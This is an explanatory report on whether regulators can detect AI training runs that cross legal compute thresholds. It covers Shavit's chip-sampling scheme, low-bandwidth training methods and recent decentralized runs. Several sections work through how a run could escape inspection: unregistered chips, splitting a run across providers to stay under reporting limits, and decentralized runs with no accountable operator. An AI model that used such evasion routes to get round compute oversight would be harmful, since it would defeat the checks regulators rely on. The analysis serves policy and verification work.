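# Detecting large AI training runs on consumer or unmonitored hardware

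## What does Shavit's monitoring scheme leave uncovered?

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Computers feed the model a batch of examples, calculate how each weight should change to improve the result, make the changes and repeat with the next batch. Training the largest models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The total FLOP used in a training run is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be.

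Governments have begun to write rules around that total, and enforcing them requires a way to check it. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors monitor the specialized chips on which large runs take place. Inspectors would still miss a run on ordinary gaming computers or unregistered specialized chips. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can train a large model on such hardware, and on what other signs the run would give off.

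### Large runs and the laws that count them

A data-center AI chip such as the NVIDIA H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. A single H100 would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so developers use thousands of chips to train one model. Each chip handles a share of the work, and the chips combine their results before the next batch begins. This requires connections of very high bandwidth (the amount of data a connection carries per second), so developers have traditionally put all the chips for a run in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that this made large runs easy to detect and limited them to a few companies. The biggest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 80,000 households use.

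A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a law or agreement applies. In the European Union, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, and they classify it as a systemic risk. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the same threshold in the text as of 27 July 2026. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider may argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its FLOP count suggests, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

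California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists New York and Illinois among the states that have imitated the law.

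Both thresholds are current as of December 2026, but both may change. The Commission has to adjust its figure as technology changes, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. As part of its review, the department has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer falls under the law. This is difficult because European regulators rely first on a notification from the provider and California relies on what developers publish and report, so someone else would have to find a developer that disclosed nothing.

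### How the scheme would work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check training runs without taking the developer's word. (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2022.) First, a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would take snapshots of the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments and store a short digital fingerprint of each snapshot for an inspector to collect later. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprints, so collecting them doesn't expose the developer's secrets.

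An inspector can learn very little from a fingerprint alone, so the owner of the chips would have to keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the weights. When an inspector presents a fingerprint, the owner has to produce the transcript that accounts for it. The inspector can then re-run selected stretches of the training to check that they produce the weights recorded in the transcript. If they do, the inspector can use the transcript to determine how much computation the run took and whether it complied with the rules. If the owner has no transcript for the fingerprint, the inspector has found an undeclared run.

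The last part of the scheme is a registry that records who owns each chip, from the factory through every sale. It is meant to stop anyone from secretly building up a large stock of chips. Inspectors would pick chips from the registry at random, confirm that each one is where its owner reported it and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, and read its log. The chips that inspectors can check this way make up the monitored pool.

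Inspectors would need to check only a few chips, because a large run leaves traces on thousands of them and finding one such chip is enough. Shavit's sampling formula is based on the probability that a sample includes at least one.

Suppose the pool holds C chips, each able to perform μ FLOP a day, and inspectors want to catch a run of H FLOP within a period of T days. If the run lasts for the whole period, it occupies H/(μT) chips, which is a share H/(μTC) of the pool. This is the hard case for the inspectors, since a shorter run of the same size would have to occupy more chips. Each chip takes a snapshot k times a day on average, at random moments, so the chance that a chip in the run has logged at least one during the period is 1 − e^(−kT). Multiplying the share by that chance gives q, the probability that one randomly chosen chip exposes the run. To succeed with probability p, inspectors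 then need a sample of s chips:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where q = [H / (μTC)] × (1 − e^(−kT))

One of Shavit's examples is Chinchilla-280B, a hypothetical model with 280 billion weights and the same ratio of model size to training data as the original Chinchilla. Training it would take 9.9×10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The calculation here assumes a pool of 100,000 chips, a 30-day period, an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, and a 90% chance of detection. At the H100's peak speed, a run lasting the full 30 days would occupy about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the pool. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of having logged a snapshot, so q is about 3.6% and s is roughly 62 inspections a month. Shavit's figure is 771 a year, or about 64 a month.

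That is a light burden for a pool of 100,000 chips, and larger runs take fewer inspections to detect. By the same formula, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 39,000 of the chips for the month, and six inspections would be enough. However, Shavit's guarantee only covers runs of at least 2H, so inspectors who want to be sure of catching runs of a given size should set H at half that size.

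### What happens when chips are missing

All of this assumes that the run takes place inside the monitored pool. The following figures extend Shavit's example by applying his formula to runs outside it, and are not his own results.

If the operator of the Chinchilla-280B run does half the work on unregistered chips, only about 1,900 chips in the pool carry traces of it. That lowers q to 1.8% and roughly doubles the required sample, to 126 inspections a month. With nine-tenths of the work outside the pool, the sample rises to about 630, which inspectors could still manage. But if the whole run is on unregistered chips, q is zero, the formula divides by zero, and no sample is large enough. Inspectors could examine all 100,000 registered chips and find every transcript in order without learning anything about the run.

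An incomplete chip registry makes extra work for inspectors, but it becomes a serious problem when the missing chips are numerous enough to carry out a whole run by themselves. Shavit acknowledges that the amount of unmonitored compute sets a lower bound on the size of run that inspectors can verifiably detect. At peak speed, 4,000 unregistered H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in roughly 29 days and 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. Real runs achieve well below peak speed, so they would take perhaps two or three times as long. Even so, unless inspectors can rule out a hidden stock of that size, they can't promise that nobody has crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, however carefully they sample the chips they know about.

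The bound depends on time as well as on the number of chips. A hidden stock of chips that runs for a year can do as much arithmetic as one twelve times its size that runs for a month. The formula covers a fixed period and a fixed pool of chips, so a month of clean inspections supports only the claim that no large undeclared run took place on registered chips during that month.

### Consumer devices, unregistered chips and split runs

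People who worry about this gap often have different kinds of hardware in mind, and the obstacles to a hidden run depend on the kind.

Shavit's scheme deliberately excludes consumer devices. Shavit wanted to leave people's personal computers alone, and thought this was possible because a consumer GPU (a graphics card for a personal computer) is poorly suited to joining thousands of others in one run. According to the scheme's appendix, an H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second, about 14 times the 64 gigabytes per second of an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. The RTX 4090 can only reach that speed inside one computer. Between homes, data has to travel over the internet, where a fast household connection of one gigabit per second carries 0.125 gigabytes per second.

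Chinchilla-280B's weights take up 560 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them once would take less than a second over the H100's links, about nine seconds over the gaming card's, and an hour and a quarter over the household connection, where chips that combine their results after every batch would spend nearly all their time waiting. Shavit judged in 2023 that low-bandwidth training is possible but carries a substantial penalty, and offered fallbacks in the appendix in case that changes. This part of the argument is the most vulnerable to progress in software, since newer training methods exchange far less data.

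The slow-link argument does not apply to data-center chips that are missing from the registry. These chips might predate the registry, come from a factory that doesn't report to it, or have gone untraced after a sale. If their owner keeps them in one building, they have the same fast links as any registered cluster and train at the same speed. Inspectors must then rely on the quality of their records and on the difficulty of acquiring, housing and powering thousands of expensive chips unnoticed. Shavit's registry is meant to cover these chips, so missing them is a failure in how the scheme operates, whereas consumer devices were never within its scope.

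An operator may also spread registered chips over several sites, which would count as evasion under some rules. For example, Kryś and colleagues describe compute structuring, in which someone divides a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. If each provider reports only on its own customers, none sees a run large enough to report, and the authorities would have to combine information from all of them to detect the full run.

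Shavit's scheme still covers a split run of this kind. The sampling formula doesn't depend on where the chips are, so q is the same whether 3,800 chips are in one hall or ten, as long as all of them are in the registry and inspectors sample from the entire pool. Each site still logs snapshots, and each snapshot still needs a transcript. If an owner tried to pass off one site's share as a small separate run, the inspector's re-run would not reproduce the weights on the chip, because those weights also reflect updates from the other sites that are missing from the transcript. The protection lapses if some of the sites are in a country that has not joined the scheme. The chips there are unregistered, so the arithmetic for missing chips applies.

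### Who is running the run

Kryś and colleagues complain that policy debates treat distributed and decentralized training as the same thing, and propose to distinguish them by who has control. In distributed training, one operator coordinates the training of a model across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Operators usually do this because it is easier to find enough electricity for a very large run at several sites than at one. In decentralized training, many independent owners pool their hardware over the internet to train one model. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect organized with contributors on different continents.

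A distributed or decentralized run may or may not use chips in the monitored pool. A large company could carry out a distributed run entirely on registered chips, while a smuggling network could use only unregistered ones. Contributors to a decentralized run might use gaming cards, rented data-center chips or a mixture. Shavit's inspectors would see whatever part of the run took place on registered chips, and the formula suggests that even a modest part may be enough to detect it.

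Decentralization changes whom inspectors can hold to account. A distributed run has an operator who has, or should have, a complete transcript. In a decentralized run, the owner of a sampled chip may hold only one replica (a full copy of the model in training) and have no record of what the other contributors did. Kryś and colleagues describe a possible end state in which contributors join without anyone's approval, the machines coordinate directly with one another, and the run continues when any of them drops out. An inspector who found a snapshot from such a run would know that the run existed but have no one to ask for the transcript. No training system had gone that far when they wrote in 2025. Every existing project still depended on some organization or central server, and inspectors could start there.

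## How can a model be trained over slow connections, and what is lost?

Shavit assumed that chips with slow links would spend most of a run waiting for one another, and so left consumer devices out of the scheme. How long they wait depends on how often they exchange data and how much they send each time. Since 2023 researchers have found ways to reduce both, though the model learns somewhat less from the same amount of computation.

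### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the usual method, data-parallel training, every replica starts with the same weights and uses its own share of the batch to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of a helpful change for each weight. The replicas then average their gradients and apply the same update, so their weights stay identical. They exchange gradients at every step, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights.

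In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, the research group Epoch AI (2025) calculated how long this would take on home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a replica must send and receive a 32-bit number per weight, which takes about eight days at 60 Mbps, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Each exchange would take less than ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million weights.

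### Exchanging less often

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a training method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Copies of the model train separately for many steps before they are synchronized.

Suppose M replicas start from shared weights θ. Each takes H steps of ordinary training on its own data without contacting the others. (H counts steps here; in Shavit's formula it stood for FLOP.) Replica m ends up with its own weights θ_m, and subtracts them from the starting weights to get its pseudo-gradient, the total change since the last exchange:

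Δ_m = θ − θ_m

The replicas send one another these pseudo-gradients and average them:

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M

An outer optimizer, a second update rule on top of the one each replica uses internally, then changes the shared weights. The usual choice is a rule with momentum, which keeps a running total v of past pseudo-gradients:

v_new = 0.9v + Δ

θ_new = θ − η(Δ + 0.9v_new)

Here η is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the change. Every replica copies θ_new and starts the next H steps from there.

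For example, if a weight is 0.50 and two replicas move it to 0.44 and 0.48, their pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. Subtracting that average would give 0.46, halfway between the two replicas. Momentum moves the weight further if earlier exchanges moved it in the same direction, and Douillard and colleagues found that using momentum works much better than plain averaging.

The result differs from that of data-parallel training because, after the first step, each replica calculates its gradients from slightly different weights. In the 2023 experiments, according to Epoch AI, replicas could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small drop in performance, which cut the data they sent by a factor of 500. Even with the same reduction, Epoch's DeepSeek-V3 example would need about ten years of communication.

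*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) simulates how much bandwidth a training run needs to keep its chips computing at least half the time. For a model with 405 billion weights, data-parallel training needs about 127 gigabits per second (Gbps). Synchronizing every 100 steps lowers this to 2 Gbps, and every 300 steps to 0.7 Gbps, which is still about 12 times the typical home upload speed.

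### Training through delays and failures

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent, but the replicas still send each update in one burst and wait for it to arrive. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The replicas still send each fragment once every H steps, but the traffic is steadier. They continue training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late. The method also shortens each number in the pseudo-gradient to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo needs about 100 times less bandwidth than data-parallel training.

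One slow or broken replica can still hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) presents a version without this weakness. A central program called the syncer holds the shared weights, and each replica trains at its own pace. When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer waits until a minimum number of replicas, which can be as low as one, have reported. It then allows the others a short grace period, as long as this doesn't delay training, and merges the updates it has received. Replicas that have processed more data count for more, and offline replicas are left out until they return.

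To test this, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens while simulating the chip failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, which occur more than once a minute. With eight replicas, the system spent 88% of its available computing time on useful work. Data-parallel training managed 58%, even with a mechanism for continuing without the failed chips. The two models scored almost the same on text benchmarks, at 69.8% and 69.7%. On image benchmarks, the new method scored slightly lower, at 58.6% against 59.4%.

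Another experiment, which mixed two types of Google chip running at different speeds, showed that the grace period was important. When the syncer waited for all eight replicas, the model averaged 37.6% on image benchmarks, but the faster chips were idle part of the time. When the syncer went ahead as soon as one replica had reported, the score fell to 25.7%. Adding the grace period raised it to 37.0% with no idle time. This matters for unmonitored hardware because scattered machines are likely to be uneven and unreliable.

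*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, also describes a run over real long-distance links. The team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. In a separate simulation with eight data centers, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 Gbps to 0.84 Gbps. Many data centers already have links of 2 to 5 Gbps, but even 2 Gbps is more than 30 times the typical home upload speed.

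### Sending smaller updates

Home connections therefore require much smaller messages as well as fewer of them. SparseLoCo, another method from 2025, combines DiLoCo's separate training steps with heavy compression. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet.

After its H steps, a replica calculates its pseudo-gradient Δ as before and adds e, the part of earlier pseudo-gradients that it has not yet sent. It sends only the largest values in the total, rounded to a few levels, and keeps the rest for later:

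message = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ))

e_new = βe + Δ − message

Top-k selects the k values furthest from zero, and Q rounds them. Lidin and colleagues set β to 0.95, so whatever a replica does not send shrinks by 5% each round. Small changes that recur over many rounds add up until they are large enough to send, and those that soon reverse cancel out.

They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to identify its position among the 4,096. That makes 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block, or about 0.22 bits per weight. An uncompressed update takes 32 bits per weight, about 146 times as much.

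An uncompressed update for a model with 72.7 billion weights is about 291 GB and takes about 11 hours to upload at 60 Mbps. The compressed update is 2 GB and takes 4.4 minutes, which is tolerable if the replicas exchange updates every 30 steps, as Lidin and colleagues' did.

Rounding to 2 bits is risky on its own. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues compressed the pseudo-gradients in Decoupled DiLoCo to 4 bits per value, the model's error rose by only 0.09%, but at 2 bits it rose by 32%. SparseLoCo probably works at 2 bits largely because each replica tracks the rounding error and corrects for it in later messages.

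The 4.4 minutes also exclude the download. Each replica needs the messages of all the others, which total about 38 GB with 20 replicas, the maximum that Lidin and colleagues allowed per round. Downloading them would take 84 minutes at 60 Mbps, or ten minutes at 500 Mbps. Yet Lidin and colleagues report an average of only 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with limits of 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a 2 GB upload alone takes 145 seconds at 110 Mbps. The timing would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second rather than megabits, in which case the links were up to eight times faster than stated.

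### When the model doesn't fit on one device

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require each participant to hold a full copy of the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 72.7 billion weights takes up 145 GB, and training needs several times more memory for gradients and the optimizer's records. An RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 GB. Each participant in Lidin and colleagues' run needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-center AI chips.

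Owners of small devices can get around this with pipeline parallelism, which splits the model's layers among several devices. The first device runs its layers on some text and sends the results, called activations, to the device with the next layers, and so on through the model. Gradients then travel back along the same chain. To keep every device busy, the operator splits the batch into small pieces, so the first device can start on the next piece while the others work on earlier ones.

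Neighbouring devices have to exchange data in every step, so they can't save bandwidth by waiting 30 or 500 steps. In Lidin and colleagues' run, the layers pass on 8,192 numbers per token, and each participant processes 192 texts of 2,048 tokens per step. With these settings and two bytes per number, a device would have to send its neighbour 6.4 GB of activations per step. That would take 14 minutes at 60 Mbps, and sending the gradients back would take as long again. Participants in the actual run needed only about 40 seconds to compute a step.

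The startup Pluralis Research shrinks these exchanges by training the model so that the activations sent between devices always lie in a small subspace, a restricted set of directions that both devices know in advance. The sender can describe them with far fewer numbers, just as two coordinates are enough to locate a point on the floor of a three-dimensional room. Epoch AI reports that this shrinks the activations by a factor of up to 100, and that Pluralis has used the method to train a model with 8 billion weights. A 100-fold reduction would cut the 14 minutes in the example above to about nine seconds.

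Slow connections are also less of a problem for larger models. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that devices have to send but quadruples the arithmetic they do, so they spend a smaller share of their time on communication. Epoch AI credits this observation to the 2023 paper on SWARM, a system for pipeline parallelism over unreliable networks. SWARM also keeps the pipeline from breaking when a device slows down or disconnects, by redirecting work to other devices.

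An operator could combine the two approaches, with each group of small devices holding one replica and the groups exchanging pseudo-gradients now and then.

### The price in extra computation

Charles and colleagues compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, from DiLoCo and from data-parallel training on the same amount of data. They trained models of different sizes using DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas, which exchanged pseudo-gradients every 30 steps. In the table, a positive number means that DiLoCo did worse.

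| Weights in the model | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More replicas made the result worse, but the penalty generally shrank as the models grew. A single replica has no others to exchange data with, so the small gain there comes from the outer optimizer.

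Making up even a 1% difference in loss takes a lot of extra compute, because loss falls slowly as compute is added. Epoch AI used the data to estimate that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It then extrapolated that 10,000 replicas would need about six times as many FLOP as a centralized run to reach the same performance. This matches a rule in which every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, since 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6.

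The factor of 1.5 probably overstates the penalty for large models. In Charles and colleagues' fits, loss falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.096), where N is the number of weights. They increased the training data in line with N, so compute grew with N² and loss fell with compute to the power of −0.048. By that relationship, moving from one replica to eight costs a factor of 2.3 in compute for the model with 35 million weights, 1.5 at 550 million and 1.35 at 2.4 billion. If 1.35 applied to every eightfold increase, 10,000 replicas would cost a factor of about four instead of six. (These conversions are a rough check on Epoch's estimate and don't appear in either source.)

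Neither extrapolation deserves much confidence, because nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 replicas. Charles and colleagues tested up to eight. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested up to 16, where results were slightly worse, and Lidin and colleagues combined at most 20 per round. Thousands of replicas might also work badly because, in Charles and colleagues' results, the best total batch size grew only with about the cube root of the number of replicas. If that continued, 10,000 replicas would share a batch only 23 times as large as the best batch for one, so each would process very little data per step.

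Charles and colleagues found no penalty for models of 2.4 billion weights or more when training used only two replicas. This is encouraging for companies that want to split a run between two data centers, but it is little evidence about home computers, since a run on those would probably involve far more replicas.

The penalty depends on the number of replicas, which may be much smaller than the number of devices. If 10,000 gaming cards were split into groups of 50, with each group holding one replica, there would be 200 replicas, and Epoch's rule would give a factor of about 2.8. The groups would also lose some time passing activations between cards.

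Any such penalty makes a hidden run harder, because the operator needs more chips or more time to produce the same model. It also means that a decentralized run reaches a legal compute threshold with a weaker model, since the threshold applies to the FLOP actually used. With a sixfold penalty, a decentralized run just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would produce a model that a single data center could train with about 1.7×10^24 FLOP.

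## How large a model has been trained this way, and how far could it go?

The largest internet training run whose compute is known used about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it ran on data-center chips. The best example on mostly consumer hardware used about a sixteenth as much compute as that run.

| Run | Completed | Weights | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
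| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 nodes |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1×10^22 | About 60 contributors at a time with gaming or professional cards, plus 44 machines run by Pluralis |

### Runs on data-center chips

INTELLECT-1 showed that a model of this size could be trained over ordinary internet connections, but the model was weak. It scored 32.7% when Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. An early version of Consilience 40B, from the startup Nous Research, had four times as many weights and scored 24.2%. The number of weights is a poor guide to what a run has achieved.

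Covenant-72B was much better. The company Covenant AI organized the run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A program called Gauntlet tested participants' updates on samples of data, rewarded those that improved the model, and filtered out those that looked copied or faulty. At least 70 participants contributed at some point.

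Seventeen participants with eight B200s each had at least 136 data-center chips between them, which is not typical home equipment. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* nevertheless describes the participants as miners on home internet connections.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

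| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 |

This is a respectable result, since Meta used nearly twice as many tokens. But LLaMA-2-70B dates from July 2023, and Covenant AI could draw on better training data than Meta had then, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much training over the internet hurt performance. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned by 2026.

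Other projects have announced larger models, though none appears to have finished training one. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes the early training of a model with 100 billion weights at about 65% of data-center speed. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the hardware was 48 A100s, an older data-center chip, at five sites in the United States. At the 30% of peak speed that Cruz reports, those chips perform about 4.5×10^15 FLOP per second. Training the model on 20 tokens per weight, roughly Chinchilla's ratio, would take more than eight years. Orion-100B is good evidence that pipeline parallelism works for a model of that size, but 48 chips are far too few to train it fully. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion weights on four nodes.

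After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves made the most ambitious announcement, promising a model with a trillion weights. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reported the promise, and BlockEden.xyz gave mid-to-late May as the date. There is no public sign that anyone completed this run.

The same part of the network instead produced Teutonic-I, a model with 8.6 billion weights, between June and August. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition in which each entrant took the current best model, trained it further on hardware they chose, and submitted the result as a challenger. The challenger replaced the current best model if it predicted text measurably better. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded. The final model averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

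Such a relay needs very little bandwidth, because entrants exchange only finished weights. But every entrant must be able to train the whole model alone, and the losers' work is wasted. It is also hard to tell how much computation went into the winner. The planned successor has 110 billion weights, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes an untrained starting version with random weights.

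### A run on mostly consumer hardware

Pluralis-8B provides more evidence about the devices that Shavit left out. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), Pluralis Research trained it on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, with 330 contributor machines taking part at different times. Pluralis allowed only consumer and professional graphics cards and one type of data-center card, the L40S, to show that the method doesn't depend on the most powerful chips.

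The system divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Each machine held one stage, and several machines held copies of the same stage. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself. Contributors could join only the five middle stages, and Pluralis kept four machines of its own in each of those. Only Pluralis's machines averaged the copies' weights, because an unreliable contributor might have dropped out partway through.

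Pluralis therefore supplied a large part of the hardware. The first and last stages held 30% of the network's computing capacity, and each machine in them had the capacity of an RTX PRO 6000, a high-end workstation card. If Pluralis used the same card for its 20 machines in the middle stages, its share was about 56%. (This is an estimate from the paper's figures and doesn't appear in the paper.)

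Many of the contributors' machines were also probably servers rather than home computers, despite the description "mostly consumer GPUs". The median contributor had 504 GB of system memory, many times what a home computer has. Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55% of the 330 machines, but gaming cards were only about half of those online in late May and 40% by late June, when the L40S had become the most common card. All of the machines needed a download speed of at least 200 Mbps.

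Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times. A new machine usually had to spend 500 steps catching up before its work counted, which took about seven hours at the run's usual pace. That would rule out many people who turn their computers off at night. Training held up well when machines left, however. When a large group left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose but came back down within a few thousand steps.

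Avraham and colleagues measured efficiency as tokens processed per unit of peak computing capacity, and the network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. The effect on learning is less clear. They found that a similar run on a dedicated cluster had a slightly better training loss, but they don't report the size of the gap, and the cluster run stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The cluster run also used the same compression, so the comparison covers the damage from unreliable machines but not any damage from compression. In a smaller experiment with about a billion weights, compression made no visible difference over roughly 10,000 steps.

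### How many devices would a larger run need?

The figures for Pluralis-8B allow a rough estimate, which is not in the paper. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. At the network's steady speed of 170,000 tokens per second, that is

170,000 × 6 × 8.6×10^9 ≈ 8.8×10^15 FLOP per second.

At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 36 years. To finish in 100 days, the network would have to be about 130 times larger. It had roughly 104 machines at any one time, including Pluralis's own, so the larger network would need about 14,000 machines with the same average capacity. An RTX 4090 has less than half that capacity, so a network of only RTX 4090s would need more than 30,000. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take ten times as many machines in either case.

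Far more than 14,000 people own suitable cards, but recruiting them would be difficult. Attempts to join Pluralis-8B came from only 612 distinct internet addresses, even though the project advertised openly, which a secret project could hardly do.

The estimate also assumes that efficiency would hold, but it might not. Pluralis chose not to add machines to its last stage, even though that stage was slowing the network, because more copies of it would have slowed learning. A bigger model would ease this problem. Chinchilla-280B, which needs about 10^25 FLOP, has 33 times as many weights as Pluralis-8B, so most of the extra machines could hold extra layers, and the number of copies would only have to rise about fourfold.

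But if each machine held as many weights as before, every piece of text would pass through more than 200 stages instead of seven, and nobody has tried a pipeline that long over the internet. In Pluralis's system, a coordinating computer handles each handover between stages, and the delays add up. Slow links matter less for larger models, but Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the extra stages would offset part of that advantage.

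### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

The runs so far were all pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers increasingly follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, where the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely.

Most of this work suits scattered hardware, because the machines that generate the attempts don't need to communicate with one another. Each one downloads the current weights and sends back text. According to Epoch AI, the attempts can come from a model version two to five updates old, so the machines can keep working while they download new weights.

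Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. It took QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and trained it further with attempts from more than 800 nodes. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 64 GB, which a 500 Mbps connection can download in 17 minutes. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is tens of kilobytes of text, which a 60 Mbps connection can upload in a fraction of a second. Memory is a bigger obstacle for home users. Two RTX 4090s can't hold 64 GB, so home users would have to compress the model or split it among several cards.

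In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating attempts at problems used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, partly because Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that had all scored the same and so taught the model nothing. About 80% of the run's compute therefore needed no fast links between machines. If reinforcement learning grows as a share of training, more of the total compute can move to hardware outside the monitored pool. Inspectors who found only the cluster that updates the weights would underestimate the run's compute several-fold.

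INTELLECT-2 also shows that an operator can avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from a published model. Still, a single site seems more economical for anyone who can get one. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, centrally.

### Will decentralized runs catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet at frontier scale was probably feasible, but that nobody was likely to assemble enough hardware for it this decade. Its case for feasibility starts from INTELLECT-1, which used only simple methods to save bandwidth. Epoch calculated that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections, and 64 times as much compute if the training data grew in proportion. Sending updates while training continues, as in Streaming DiLoCo, would allow another four times as much compute. Together, these changes would allow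 a run of about 1.5×10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B has since confirmed part of this estimate, with seven times as many weights as INTELLECT-1, though it was trained on a similar amount of data.

Epoch found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. Frontier runs were still about 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

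The 20-fold rate looks too high. It reflects a 600,000-fold increase from a very small base, since the 2020 runs must have used about 10^18 FLOP or less, which one H100 could now perform in roughly an hour. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute grew eightfold in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year. The frontier is growing at least that fast, so at that rate the gap would never close. Growth of 20-fold a year would have put the record near 10^25 FLOP by December 2026, but no completed run larger than Covenant-72B has become public since March.

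Training runs on consumer hardware are further behind the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that Grok 4, the largest run known in late 2025, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is 16,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

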